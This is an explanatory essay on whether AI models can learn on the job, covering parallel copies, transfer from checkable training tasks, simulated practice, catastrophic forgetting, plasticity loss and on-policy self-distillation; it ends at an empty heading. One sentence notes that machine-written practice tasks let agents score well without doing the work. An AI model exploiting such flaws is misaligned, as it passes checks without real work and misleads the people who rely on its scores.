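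In one recent project, Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 copies of itself or other agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. No single context window could have held all that work. But software serves unusually well as memory for the agents writing it, because the code records most of their decisions and the tests show immediately when an agent has broken something. A sales team leaves a much less complete record of its work.

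In-context learning can already replace training when the task is short, the feedback is quick and the model has most of the skills it needs. With good notes, a model can probably also keep track of the facts of a job for months, such as who approves what and which supplier is always late. But no one has shown that in-context learning can replace the slow change in judgement that makes a fifth-year engineer better than a first-year engineer with the same documents.

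It also doesn't remove the need for sequential experience, since six months on a job still take the model six months. The developer can copy the result afterwards, which an employer can't do with a person. But if a hundred copies learn in different offices, they produce separate histories of 13 million tokens each. For one model to benefit from all of them, someone must either condense 1.3 billion tokens into a single context window or train the lessons into the weights.

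## Can many short, parallel or simulated experiences replace one long one?

A developer that can train lessons into a model's weights doesn't need any single copy of the model to have a long career. It can combine the lessons from many separate attempts at different tasks. According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the leading developers are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different environments, will more or less produce general intelligence. They hope a model will learn to recover from errors and make progress on a vague goal, and then do the same in occupations it never trained for.

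### A thousand careers in fourteen months

One learner working day and night would need about 1,140 years to spend 10,000 hours on each of 1,000 occupations. If 1,000 copies of a model each took up one occupation and worked at the same pace, they would all finish in less than 14 months.

The copies' 10 million hours come to 125 billion tokens at Epoch AI's estimate of 100,000 tokens per working day. If the model needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, the total would be 125 trillion tokens, still within the range Patel gives for frontier models. Writing that much would cost about $6 billion at the retail price of $50 per million output tokens listed on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Rereading earlier text at every step and training on the results would add to the cost. But a developer with a billion users could spread the cost among them, and the $6 billion for output would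 come to about $6 per user.

Giving each occupation to one copy also keeps that occupation's lessons in order, but the copy can't speed up outside events. A person who works 2,000 hours a year sees 20 quarterly results over 10,000 hours, while the copy sees four. Ten copies per occupation would cut the wait to six weeks, but then no copy would get past its first 1,000 hours. If merging works well, the developer could restore some of the order by merging the copies' lessons after every 100 hours and starting the next round from the improved model.

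### What does merging lose?

Copies of one model tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes, so their experience overlaps. If the results of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then *n* copies provide as much evidence about the average result as this number of independent trials:

n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

With ρ = 0.1, a thousand copies testing a sales strategy are worth only about ten independent trials. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, raises a similar worry about research in the podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*. If every AI scientist thought like Einstein, who disliked the randomness in quantum mechanics, progress in that field might stop. Developers can instruct copies to take different approaches, and if this lowered ρ to 0.01, the thousand copies would be worth about 91 independent trials. But instructions can't remove the correlation that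 comes from working in the same economy.

Merging also favours lessons that many copies share. Training averages the updates from all the records, so if 1,000 copies work in 1,000 offices, a fact about one office makes up roughly a thousandth of the update. Checking an invoice before sending it can quickly become a habit because it is useful in every office. But the fact that a particular client pays only in March helps just one copy, and similar-looking clients elsewhere may need to be handled differently.

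Patel's example is Cursor Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same kind of thing from all of them, which is whether programmers accept its suggestions. Patel had not seen a model learn different kinds of things for different users in this way, because one user's sessions contain too little data.

On a small scale, models seem to lose little performance when they combine skills. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in five simulated environments, including an online shop, a search engine and a crafting game. Training on all five together gave results comparable to training on them one after another. When a 7-billion-weight model that had learned the shop was then trained on the crafting game, its shop score fell only from 86.5% to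 86.3%. It scored 82.5% at crafting, slightly better than the 80.9% of a model trained only on that game.

Tasks from a thousand occupations can conflict in more ways than tasks from five toy environments. *CARE-RL* (2026) proposes a way to reduce conflicts between domains when one model trains on several, and other researchers balance the tasks or train on them in stages. The order of the stages can matter too. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, switching the order of the same two training environments changed the score on an unseen third by up to 16 points. So researchers may have to consider order even when they use a method designed to avoid long sequences.

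### Where the approach has worked

The best evidence that AI can learn from a large quantity of experience comes from mathematics. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more through trial and error, according to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

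Someone who spent ten minutes on each of those 100 million proofs would need 1,900 years, so AlphaProof was a very inefficient learner by human standards. Yet Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Sanderson attributes the missed gold to that year's two combinatorics problems, which were more like puzzles and harder to prepare for. AlphaProof's developers also acknowledged weaknesses on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia (2025).

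By 2026, AI was producing new research. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes had been that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann lowered this to 240, and then GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. OpenAI also reports that Astra improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had improved for over 80 years. The model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath problem set.

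These results are stronger evidence for the bet than the olympiad medal, because the open problems had no known answers and the model had to go beyond its training tasks. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't separate their effects, so it isn't clear how much came from practice on checkable problems.

### Quick checks and exact resets

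Mathematics and programming have the advantage that a program can check a formal proof or a bug fix without waiting for the outside world, and that a developer can restore the starting point exactly.

Exact resets make credit assignment much easier. Suppose an agent repairing software reaches step 40 and can either patch a function or rewrite it. The developer can save the program there and run 100 continuations of each choice. If 70 of the rewrites succeed but only 50 of the patches do, the gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A founder whose company did well after a product rewrite has only that one result and can't find out what a patch would have led to.

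Automatic checks let the practice continue without people. Sanderson imagines an AI that spends ten years extending Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, unsupervised and adding only correct theorems. Patel thinks formal checking has mattered less to recent progress than the ability to retry problems. He notes that the reasoning OpenAI released for its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in a plane, contained no Lean. But people had to read that argument to confirm it, which limits how much a system can explore by itself.

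Neither kind of check would show whether a new theorem is worth having. Sanderson and Patel discuss the example of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Lagrange noticed that symmetry might explain which equations have a general formula for their solutions, but he didn't solve the problem. About fifty years later, Abel proved that equations of the fifth degree have no such formula, and Galois developed the more general idea. The French academy rejected Galois's papers, which were hard to follow and incomplete. Mathematicians didn't agree on the concept's value until about a century after Lagrange's work. An RLVR system would have given the idea no reward for most of that time, so even mathematics has some of the slow feedback that makes company building hard to learn.

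### Checkable but not replayable

Patel argues that people overstate how much easy checking explains the progress in mathematics and code, because a domain must also be replayable, or "grindable" in Patel's word. For example, it is easy to check whether an online order went through, but if a thousand agents tried the same purchase on Amazon, the company would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites for agents to practise on, though Patel describes this as slow and laborious.

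In other kinds of work, no amount of labour can reproduce a situation exactly. A verdict is a clear result, but a lawyer can't argue the same case before the same jury a thousand times. A company's success takes years to become clear, and by then its market has changed. A trading program can practise on old prices, but the records don't show how other traders would have reacted to its orders. Patel concludes that learners in these domains must get more from each experience, because they can't make up for inefficiency with repetition.

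The need for resets already affects which tasks end up in training. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, started with 430 office tasks and dropped 27 that relied on outside services with usage limits or didn't run the same way every time. The share was small, but they had designed all the tasks for automatic practice. Far more of the work in an ordinary office depends on people and services outside anyone's control.

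Computer use is the easiest of Patel's cases to test because developers have built many of the missing copies. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim, using 31 imitation websites that nobody can redesign or block during the test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older version, whose tasks typically take people about two minutes. It completed 20.6% of the new tasks, which take a median of 1.6 hours, and scored 54.8% with partial credit.

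Later models did better. GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% partial credit on the tasks that work without internet access. But a model can earn high partial credit and still leave many tasks unfinished. On a version with modified tasks and grading, Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% for tasks fully completed.

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) compared agents with people on 300 tasks across phones, desktop computers and the web. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of the tasks, while people completed 77.3%. All three leading models beat people on Linux, but the best model scores on macOS and iOS were 26 and 34 points below the human scores.

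This pattern partly fits Patel's explanation. Developers can copy a Linux machine cheaply on almost any hardware, while macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. But Shen and colleagues could still reset the Apple systems by cloning them, so exact replay is possible there too. The models may simply have seen less of those systems during training.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that developers often train specialised computer-use models in checkable environments generated in bulk, and that several general models now have higher reported scores than people on the older, shorter tasks. This roughly matches Patel's prediction that progress would be rapid once AI could write faithful imitations of websites itself. Websites are software, so copying them is mainly a matter of effort, but the same effort would not produce a faithful imitation of a jury.

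### How far does the training carry over?

If developers can't build practice environments for law or business, simulated experience can replace long experience in those fields only if skills carry over from the domains where they can. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much skills carry over.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open model with a trillion weights on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside tests. One test required agents to build complete systems over several hours, unlike anything in the training, and the model went from completing 1 of 20 tasks to 5. Twenty tasks are too few to establish the size of that gain, but the improvement over all the tests together is very unlikely to be chance.

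The model seems to have learned better working habits more than new facts. In one set of tests, half of the original model's failed attempts passed at least 86% of the checks on the new feature. After training, the model was better at meeting every requirement, testing the cases the instructions described, and leaving working parts of the program alone. In one task, the original model removed unwanted movement from a web page partly by deleting things it was supposed to keep.

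Such habits can carry over to a different kind of work. The 363 office tasks that Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues used for training included no software engineering, yet the model's score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%. Part of the training was imitating a stronger model, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the gains. The researchers in both experiments work at Surge AI, which made the training tasks, and each experiment used a single training run.

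Xi and colleagues found much weaker transfer. Their 7-billion-weight model gained 41 points on average in the environment where it trained, but only 3.4 in the others. Most of the exceptions make sense. For example, practice at searching for answers raised the model's score in the online shop from 29% to 47%, because shopping also requires good search terms. Larger models might transfer more because they start with more knowledge, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

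Some tasks can't be checked exactly even after they are finished. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, rewarded a 4-billion-weight model for correct answers to mathematics problems. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although its training included almost no programming. On a test of open-ended conversation, its win rate against an older model rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. But when they trained it on conversations and scored its replies with a model of human preferences, the win rate reached 79.4%, and its mathematics improved almost as much as it had with checked answers.

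So checkable tasks improved conversation a good deal but left out qualities that can't be checked against an exact answer. A model of human preferences can supply some of them, but it can only reward judgement that people already recognise, so it wouldn't help much with a business strategy that most experts wrongly reject.

The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science, which are heavily covered in pretraining text, and very little benefit for less common subjects such as abstract logic. On this evidence, law looks more promising than the internal politics of a particular company, because lawyers have published an enormous amount. Patel asks whether a model with enough RLVR could have advised Lyndon Johnson better in his 1948 Senate race than his own judgement did. None of these experiments comes close to answering that,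 because they test whether a model can complete a well-specified task, while much of a politician's skill lies in working out what needs to be done.

### Can a model practise in its own simulations?

A model might also create the missing practice itself, which Patel calls "dreaming". After working with a user for a while, the model would write training environments that resemble the user's business, try different strategies in them, and update its weights based on what worked. Each hour of real experience could then support many hours of practice, as it does for EfficientZero in Atari games. Patel presents the idea as speculative because a business is much harder to simulate than a game.

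Silver and Sutton point out that agents trained in simulators mastered Go, poker and several video games but not open-ended problems in the real world. Designers could write down the rules of those games and define exactly what counted as winning. A program that follows the rules of Go is a perfect simulator of Go. A company planning a new product can't write down rules for how its customers will react, because that is what it wants to find out. Practice in a simulator can turn knowledge into skill, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from both the simulator and the agent's earlier training.

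An agent also learns the simulator's mistakes. Xi and colleagues found a mild form of this in BabyAI, a simple grid world that lists the available actions at every step. A model trained there came to depend on the list. This did no harm in BabyAI, but when they moved the model to the online shop, which provides no list, it scored 10%, compared with 29% for the same model without any training.

More practice can make such errors worse, because an agent searching for the best strategy also finds ones the simulator overrates. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 pricing strategies that are in fact equally good, and the simulator's estimates of yearly profit contain random errors with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking strategy will seem to earn about $32,000 more than average, entirely because of error. With a million strategies, the false gain rises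 to about $49,000.

A flawed simulator can still be useful. If the strategies' true profits vary as much as the simulator's errors do, the best-looking of 1,000 strategies will seem to earn about $46,000 more than average but really earn about half that. The agent could then try the ten best-looking strategies on real customers and correct the simulator before practising again. Silver and Sutton recommend a similar cycle, in which an agent keeps updating its model of the world as it acts. This needs far less real experience than learning without a simulator, but the agent still has to wait for the customers in each round.

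Language models have not always written realistic practice tasks, either. Many of the tasks a language model proposed for OSWorld 2.0 had unrealistic documents, strung together unrelated steps, or let an agent score well without doing the work. Trained annotators ended up creating about 90% of the final tasks. Better models may reduce these problems. Simulation may also add little when an agent has simpler help. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports this result for agents that already have tutorials to follow.

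### Can a company learn faster than a person?

A company that trains models may learn quickly even if the models themselves learn slowly. It can look for valuable skills that its models lack, pay experts to create tasks for those skills, and include the tasks in the next training run. AI systems already help with parts of this process.

Progress in mathematics gives some idea of the speed. AlphaProof and its companion system earned their silver-medal score in July 2024, and GPT-6 Astra was improving results about prime numbers in September 2026. Most people who win an olympiad medal at school take more than two years to reach that level of research. But the systems came from different companies, so this compares a person with an industry that has many researchers and very large budgets. Mathematics is also about as replayable as a subject can be.

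Critics object that this process looks nothing like human learning. To teach a model to run a restaurant, a developer might collect the emails and accounts of hundreds of successful restaurants, or simulate a restaurant and its diners. Preparing the data or simulation could be slow or expensive, and it could be impossible if the necessary records don't exist.

Defenders reply that people would prepare this way too if they could copy a skill from one person to another. A $10 million simulated restaurant would be absurd for a single owner, but a developer that used the resulting skill in 100,000 restaurants would pay $100 for each. On this view, elaborate training makes sense for anyone who can learn a skill once and deploy it many times, and using it doesn't prove that the model couldn't have learned in the ordinary way. Defenders also expect more capable models to need less of this preparation,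 although developers may keep using it wherever a little extra skill is worth a lot.

The reply explains why a developer would choose expensive training, but it doesn't show that current models have a cheaper option. Some critics call this a return to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge piece by piece. They argue that a system with a general ability to learn wouldn't need custom practice for every occupation. Others answer that the label hardly matters if the company can train the system to do most of the jobs in the economy this way.

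Whether a company can do that depends partly on how much training for each occupation helps with the next. If nothing carried over, training for 1,000 occupations would cost 1,000 times as much as training for one. If each occupation made the next one 0.5% cheaper, all 1,000 would cost about as much as 199 at the original price. Transfer between any two occupations can therefore be weak and still greatly reduce the total cost, as long as it keeps adding up.

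The most sceptical view is that no amount of practice can make up for learning so slowly. Results in mathematics have refuted one argument some sceptics made for this, that language models had never produced a correct new idea in research. Their stronger argument is that conditions change during learning. Competitors respond to a successful strategy, for example, so a skill that takes years to learn may be out of date by the time it is learned. Pooling experience across copies helps when a change affects everyone, since 1,000 copies gather almost three years of experience in a day, but not when one client gets a new manager and only one copy encounters the change.

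Scarce data is even harder to get around. Therapists seldom record their sessions, and companies negotiate mergers in private. Even if they shared everything, there might not be enough. Suppose a banker becomes good at an unusual kind of merger after working on 50 of them, and a model needs 1,000 times as many. If the world produces 500 such mergers a year, the model would need a century of complete records, and running more copies of it wouldn't create more mergers. A model that needed only ten times as many as the banker could learn from one year's records.

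## Must a general learner keep learning from one continuing stream?

A model can't practise on more mergers than take place, but it could keep learning from each one it works on. Some researchers think every general learner must keep learning this way, and that a system whose training ends before people start using it will always fall short of general intelligence.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton say that language models mostly handle short exchanges, aim only at results within the current exchange, and carry little or nothing into the next. They argue that agents should instead keep learning from one stream of experience that lasts for months or years. A health agent, for example, could follow someone's sleep, exercise and diet over many months and change its advice when the old advice stopped helping.

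Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from what happens in the world rather than from an expert's judgment beforehand. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, the agent can't learn to write better recipes than the expert can recognise, but it can if someone bakes the cake and reports how it tasted. Many such signals arrive quickly, which would help when feedback is slow. For example, a watch can measure resting heart rate every night. But heart rate isn't the same as health, so they suggest having a separate network combine several measurements into one reward, and using users' satisfaction to correct it gradually.

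The essay makes a stronger case for learning from real results than for learning from one stream. Its leading example is AlphaProof, which learned from millions of separate proof attempts in an environment that resets.

### A world too big to learn once

The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton set out in a 2024 paper, is a more direct reason to think learning can't stop. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because the world contains other agents. Every agent must therefore rely on approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

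Suppose a delivery company's agent can store only one number, its forecast of daily orders. Every 100 days it moves between towns that place 20 orders a day and towns that place 80. A fixed forecast of 50 is wrong by 30 every day, and no other fixed forecast does better on average. If the agent shifts its forecast a fifth of the way towards that day's orders each evening, it is wrong by 60 on the first day after a move but by only 3 on average.

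A larger agent could store both numbers, recognise the town and stop learning. According to the hypothesis, this can't work in general because there will always be more towns than the agent has room for.

But the example doesn't show that an agent's weights have to change. The agent could write yesterday's orders in its notes and adjust its forecast from those. Silver and Sutton accept this and count adaptation within the context window as learning. The big world hypothesis is therefore a good argument for continued adaptation, but a developer who trusts in-context learning can agree with all of it.

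Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, give a formal version. They treat the agent as a program running inside its environment, so the environment is larger than the agent however much the agent grows. They define a goal called interactivity, which is roughly a measure of how complex the agent's future behaviour is while still being predictable from its past experience. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. That result depends on the goal, which rewards an agent for continuing to adapt. For example, an employer who only wants correct accounts might be satisfied with an accountant who had stopped learning, as long as the tax rules stayed the same.

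### Who should build the simulator?

Sutton and Javed, his former student, founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Any program that generates such data models a world much simpler than the real one, and leaves out things like the wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking.

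Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data are good. His example is a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To produce training data for it, a developer would first need experts to work out what the drone should learn from, whereas the drone could learn by flying.

Both want an agent to practise in simulation, but inside a model of the world that it has learned itself, because it can then correct the model whenever a prediction fails. Errors in a simulator built by people remain until someone notices them. When the interviewer pointed out that several newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep repairing those simulators after comparing them with real roads.

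That description is fair, but the work may not remain much of an obstacle. If AI programmers could compare a simulator with each day's driving records and fix its errors overnight, the cars would get most of the benefit without learning anything themselves. Correction on the spot would still be better for errors that affect only one customer or machine, because a central team has little reason to fix them.

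EfficientZero learns a model of its world and plans with it in Atari games, so Sutton's further claim that no system yet does this is too strong. Javed makes a narrower and more convincing claim that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself, as elite athletes do when they develop private terms for small parts of a movement.

### Learning by watching and by acting

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) agree that a system should learn throughout its use, but they give observation a larger role. Their proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observing, as infants do when they learn to distinguish the sounds of their native language. System B learns by acting, which is how infants learn to walk, since they don't manage it by copying adults. System M controls when each of the other two learns and from what.

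A system that learns only by observing can use huge amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at next and has trouble telling causes from coincidences. Acting lets it find out what causes what, but this takes a great many attempts. A robot that does both can use what it has learned from watching to predict the results of its actions, so it needs fewer attempts, and it can move around to collect more useful observations.

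In current language models, engineers do the work of System M by deciding that the model will train on text first and learn from rewards later. Dupoux and colleagues want the system to make these decisions itself, using signals such as its own uncertainty. They call their design a blueprint and haven't built it.

The design also includes a memory of past events, which the system can replay in shuffled batches, much as the brain replays recent experience during sleep. Learning throughout life therefore doesn't require using each event only once and in order.

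### Why new lessons erase old ones

Developers can already keep training a model after release, but the new training tends to make the model worse at what it learned earlier. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, both 0.5. It answers question A by adding the weights and question B with the first weight alone. The right answers are 1 for A and 0 for B, so the network starts out right on A and wrong on B. Training on B alone lowers the first weight to 0, which fixes B but changes the answer to A from 1 to 0.5. Training on both questions together would have set the weights to 0 and 1, making both answers correct.

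Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit it by mixing old examples with new ones, but this requires keeping the old examples and using more compute to process them again. They can also freeze the main weights and train a small set of extra ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes in skill. It adds that the brain seems to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly and mostly apart from each other in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly.

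Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is entirely curable. His remedy would give every weight its own step size, which the system would learn along with everything else. Most weights would then barely change with a new example, and only those that needed to change would move much. According to Javed, developers couldn't add this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. Oak Lab hopes to make the method work within a couple of years, but the evidence does not yet support Sutton's confidence.

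### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn new things, even if forgetting is not a problem. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether networks keep their ability to learn over a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images. It was then tested on 200 new images before moving on to another pair. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores meant the network was getting worse at learning. Well-tuned networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

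In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch at each stage, so its earlier training was helping. By the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because the network kept training on the old pictures throughout.

In the most striking failure, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Its surroundings had not changed, but in reinforcement learning an agent's data can still shift because its own behaviour determines what it sees.

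Inside these networks, many units had become almost inactive. A unit whose output is always zero contributes nothing to an answer, so ordinary training has no reason to adjust it. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing such units. It scores the usefulness *u* of each unit with a running average:

u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over the weights from the unit to the next layer. From time to time the algorithm gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb the network's answers, and it protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to learn. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, replacing about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates was enough to remove the loss of plasticity entirely.

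A simpler remedy, weight decay, also worked well in the two-picture tasks. Developers already use weight decay to train language models, so it was unclear whether these results applied to those models.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. The models read eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and went through the cycle again and again. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, then threw the copy away. At first, reading other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually the benefit began to shrink, and this happened later in larger models. The researchers fitted a formula for the turning point:

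T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks, and P is the number of weights, excluding token embeddings. With the unrounded exponent, a model with 1 billion such weights would reach the turning point after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion would reach it after about 9 trillion.

These figures seem worrying for small models, some of which are now trained on more text than that. But for a model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's estimate for frontier models, the same formula gives about 2,000 trillion tokens, well beyond his estimate of their training data. The formula is a poor guide at that size, about 16,000 times that of the largest model tested. The measured effects were also small. The 314-million-weight model became a little over 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before the trend reversed. Plasticity loss therefore looks like a problem for a model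 that trains for many years, but it hardly explains why developers freeze their models today.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, suspect that sudden switches between tasks make plasticity loss look worse than it is. They took standard tests in which the correct labels or pixel positions change all at once, and instead blended each task gradually into the next. The networks then lost much less plasticity, probably because a small change in the task leaves a good solution close to the old one, where training can still find it.

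This is reassuring for an agent whose customers' tastes drift over several years, but less so for one that changes employers. Sudden change can't be the only cause of plasticity loss. The walking robot failed in an unchanging world, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found it in small models that read all eight languages mixed together.

### Learning without stored data

The strictest form of stream learning uses each moment of experience once and discards it. Elsayed and colleagues tested standard algorithms this way on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. Even with the best of 30 settings for each task, the typical score was close to that of random play. The algorithms worked again when the researchers let them reuse stored experience.

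Stream-X, the method that fixed this, rescales observations and rewards to a standard range, keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size, and limits how far any single event can move a weight. The limit matters because a stream doesn't average out a freak event the way a batch of examples does. If a typical event pushes a weight by 0.1 and a freak one by 10, an ordinary update would move the weight 100 times as far for the freak event. Stream-X divides each push by the largest recent one, so no event can move a weight further than a fixed amount.

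With these changes, the agents often matched algorithms that store data. One learned the game *Pong* on a microcontroller, a small chip with very little memory. Another learned to steer a real four-legged robot in a laboratory. Stream learning could be useful on devices that can't store much data, or where privacy rules forbid keeping records.

Learning from a stream doesn't reduce the amount of experience an agent needs, however. Elsayed and colleagues gave each Atari agent 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play. EfficientZero had two hours and relied heavily on reusing old experience. Nilaksh and colleagues improved on earlier stream methods by also training the agent to predict what it would see next, which helps it learn more from each frame. But *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* still describes learning to walk on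 four legs or handle objects from scratch this way as inefficient. If real experience is scarce, an agent should probably store it and learn from it many times, even if the agent never stops learning.

### Turning a session into training

Models already learn quickly within a session, so a developer could try to move what they learn there into the weights. On-policy self-distillation does this by using one model as both teacher and student:

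1. The model works on a job until its context window holds useful experience, such as a client's corrections.
2. The student, which is the same model without that context, attempts a related task.
3. The teacher, which does have the context, reads the student's attempt. At each point it gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student makes a new attempt.

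If p and q are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *v* at position *t*, the loss for one attempt is

L = Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log₂ [pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)]

The inner sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero wherever the student and teacher agree. Suppose the student is predicting when a client will pay and gives April 90% and March 10%. The teacher, which has been given last year's invoices, gives the reverse. That token adds about 2.5 bits to the loss, while the ordinary words before it add almost nothing, so training mainly corrects the prediction that depends on the invoices.

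A single final reward would mark the whole forecast as wrong without showing where the error was. Self-distillation also needs no program to check the answer, and it can work with one attempt at each task, whereas GRPO needs a group of attempts. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares self-distillation with training the model to reproduce the session's transcript. He thinks reproducing the transcript would be a poor way to learn a job, because people improve by keeping a few useful lessons rather than memorising everything that happened each day.

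Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested whether a model could learn new facts this way. The model had 7 billion weights, and the new facts came from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that had happened after its pretraining. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards. No single article answers the indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

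| Method | Fully correct answers | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Imitating written answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Reading the right article when asked | 91% | 100% |

They also trained one model to answer chemistry questions, then to use software tools, then to answer medical questions. The model kept all three skills with self-distillation, whereas with ordinary imitation each skill faded when training moved to the next. This may be partly because the teacher's answers stay close to what the model would have written anyway, so the weights need to change less.

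The method depends on how well the model learns from its context. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than imitation for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. This trend suggests that the method may work well for much larger models. However, self-distillation took about four times as long as imitation, and some forgetting remained. The student's answers also had odd features, such as starting with "Based on the text" when there was no text.

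Other problems come from the teacher. If the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its attempt builds on it, and the teacher's advice on those later tokens may be of little use. Patel mentions that the teacher could instead rewrite the attempt from the error onward. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) warns that a large disagreement between teacher and student doesn't always produce a useful update. For instance, a teacher that can see the solution might favour jumping straight to it, which would be a bad habit for a student that can't see it.

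Self-distillation also can't add information that the session lacked. If the agent drew the wrong conclusion from a lost sale, the teacher will pass that conclusion on. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the teacher's extra context can include feedback on the attempt, which would help when feedback comes soon but do little for a decision whose result arrives years later.

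*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that researchers claim nearly seamless continual learning for methods of this kind. The tests so far are much smaller than that claim suggests. Epoch AI estimates that office work involves 100,000 tokens a day, so the disaster articles amount to two days of work, and a career requires far more than the three skills tested.

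### Learning from users

Some products already learn from use, as Cursor Tab does from the edits that programmers accept. Javed told Sequoia Capital that Cursor collects this feedback from many users and updates the model once on the whole batch. He thinks Cursor has also done this with Composer, its model for larger programming tasks.

Pooling data from many users avoids much of the trouble with forgetting, because a large batch covers many situations and no single user can shift the weights far. But, as Javed puts it, a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others.

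Teaching each user's copy separately would avoid this competition, but one user supplies very little data. A programmer making 200 requests a day would take about 5,500 years to make the 400 million requests that Cursor Tab receives daily. A method that needs a day of pooled feedback would therefore be useless for one person, while one that learned as efficiently as a new colleague would need only a few weeks of that person's data. This is why Patel regards continual learning and sample efficiency as closely connected problems.

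Storage is less of an obstacle. According to Transformer, a set of LoRA weights takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so a developer could keep one for each user. Safety is harder to ensure, because a model that learned from everything its users told it could learn to be racist. A developer would also have to test millions of slightly different models instead of one.

Even so, developers have a strong reason to try to make models learn from use. Patel says that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and that this does almost nothing to improve the models. Use also shows what people want and which mistakes models make in real jobs.

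### Do models need it?

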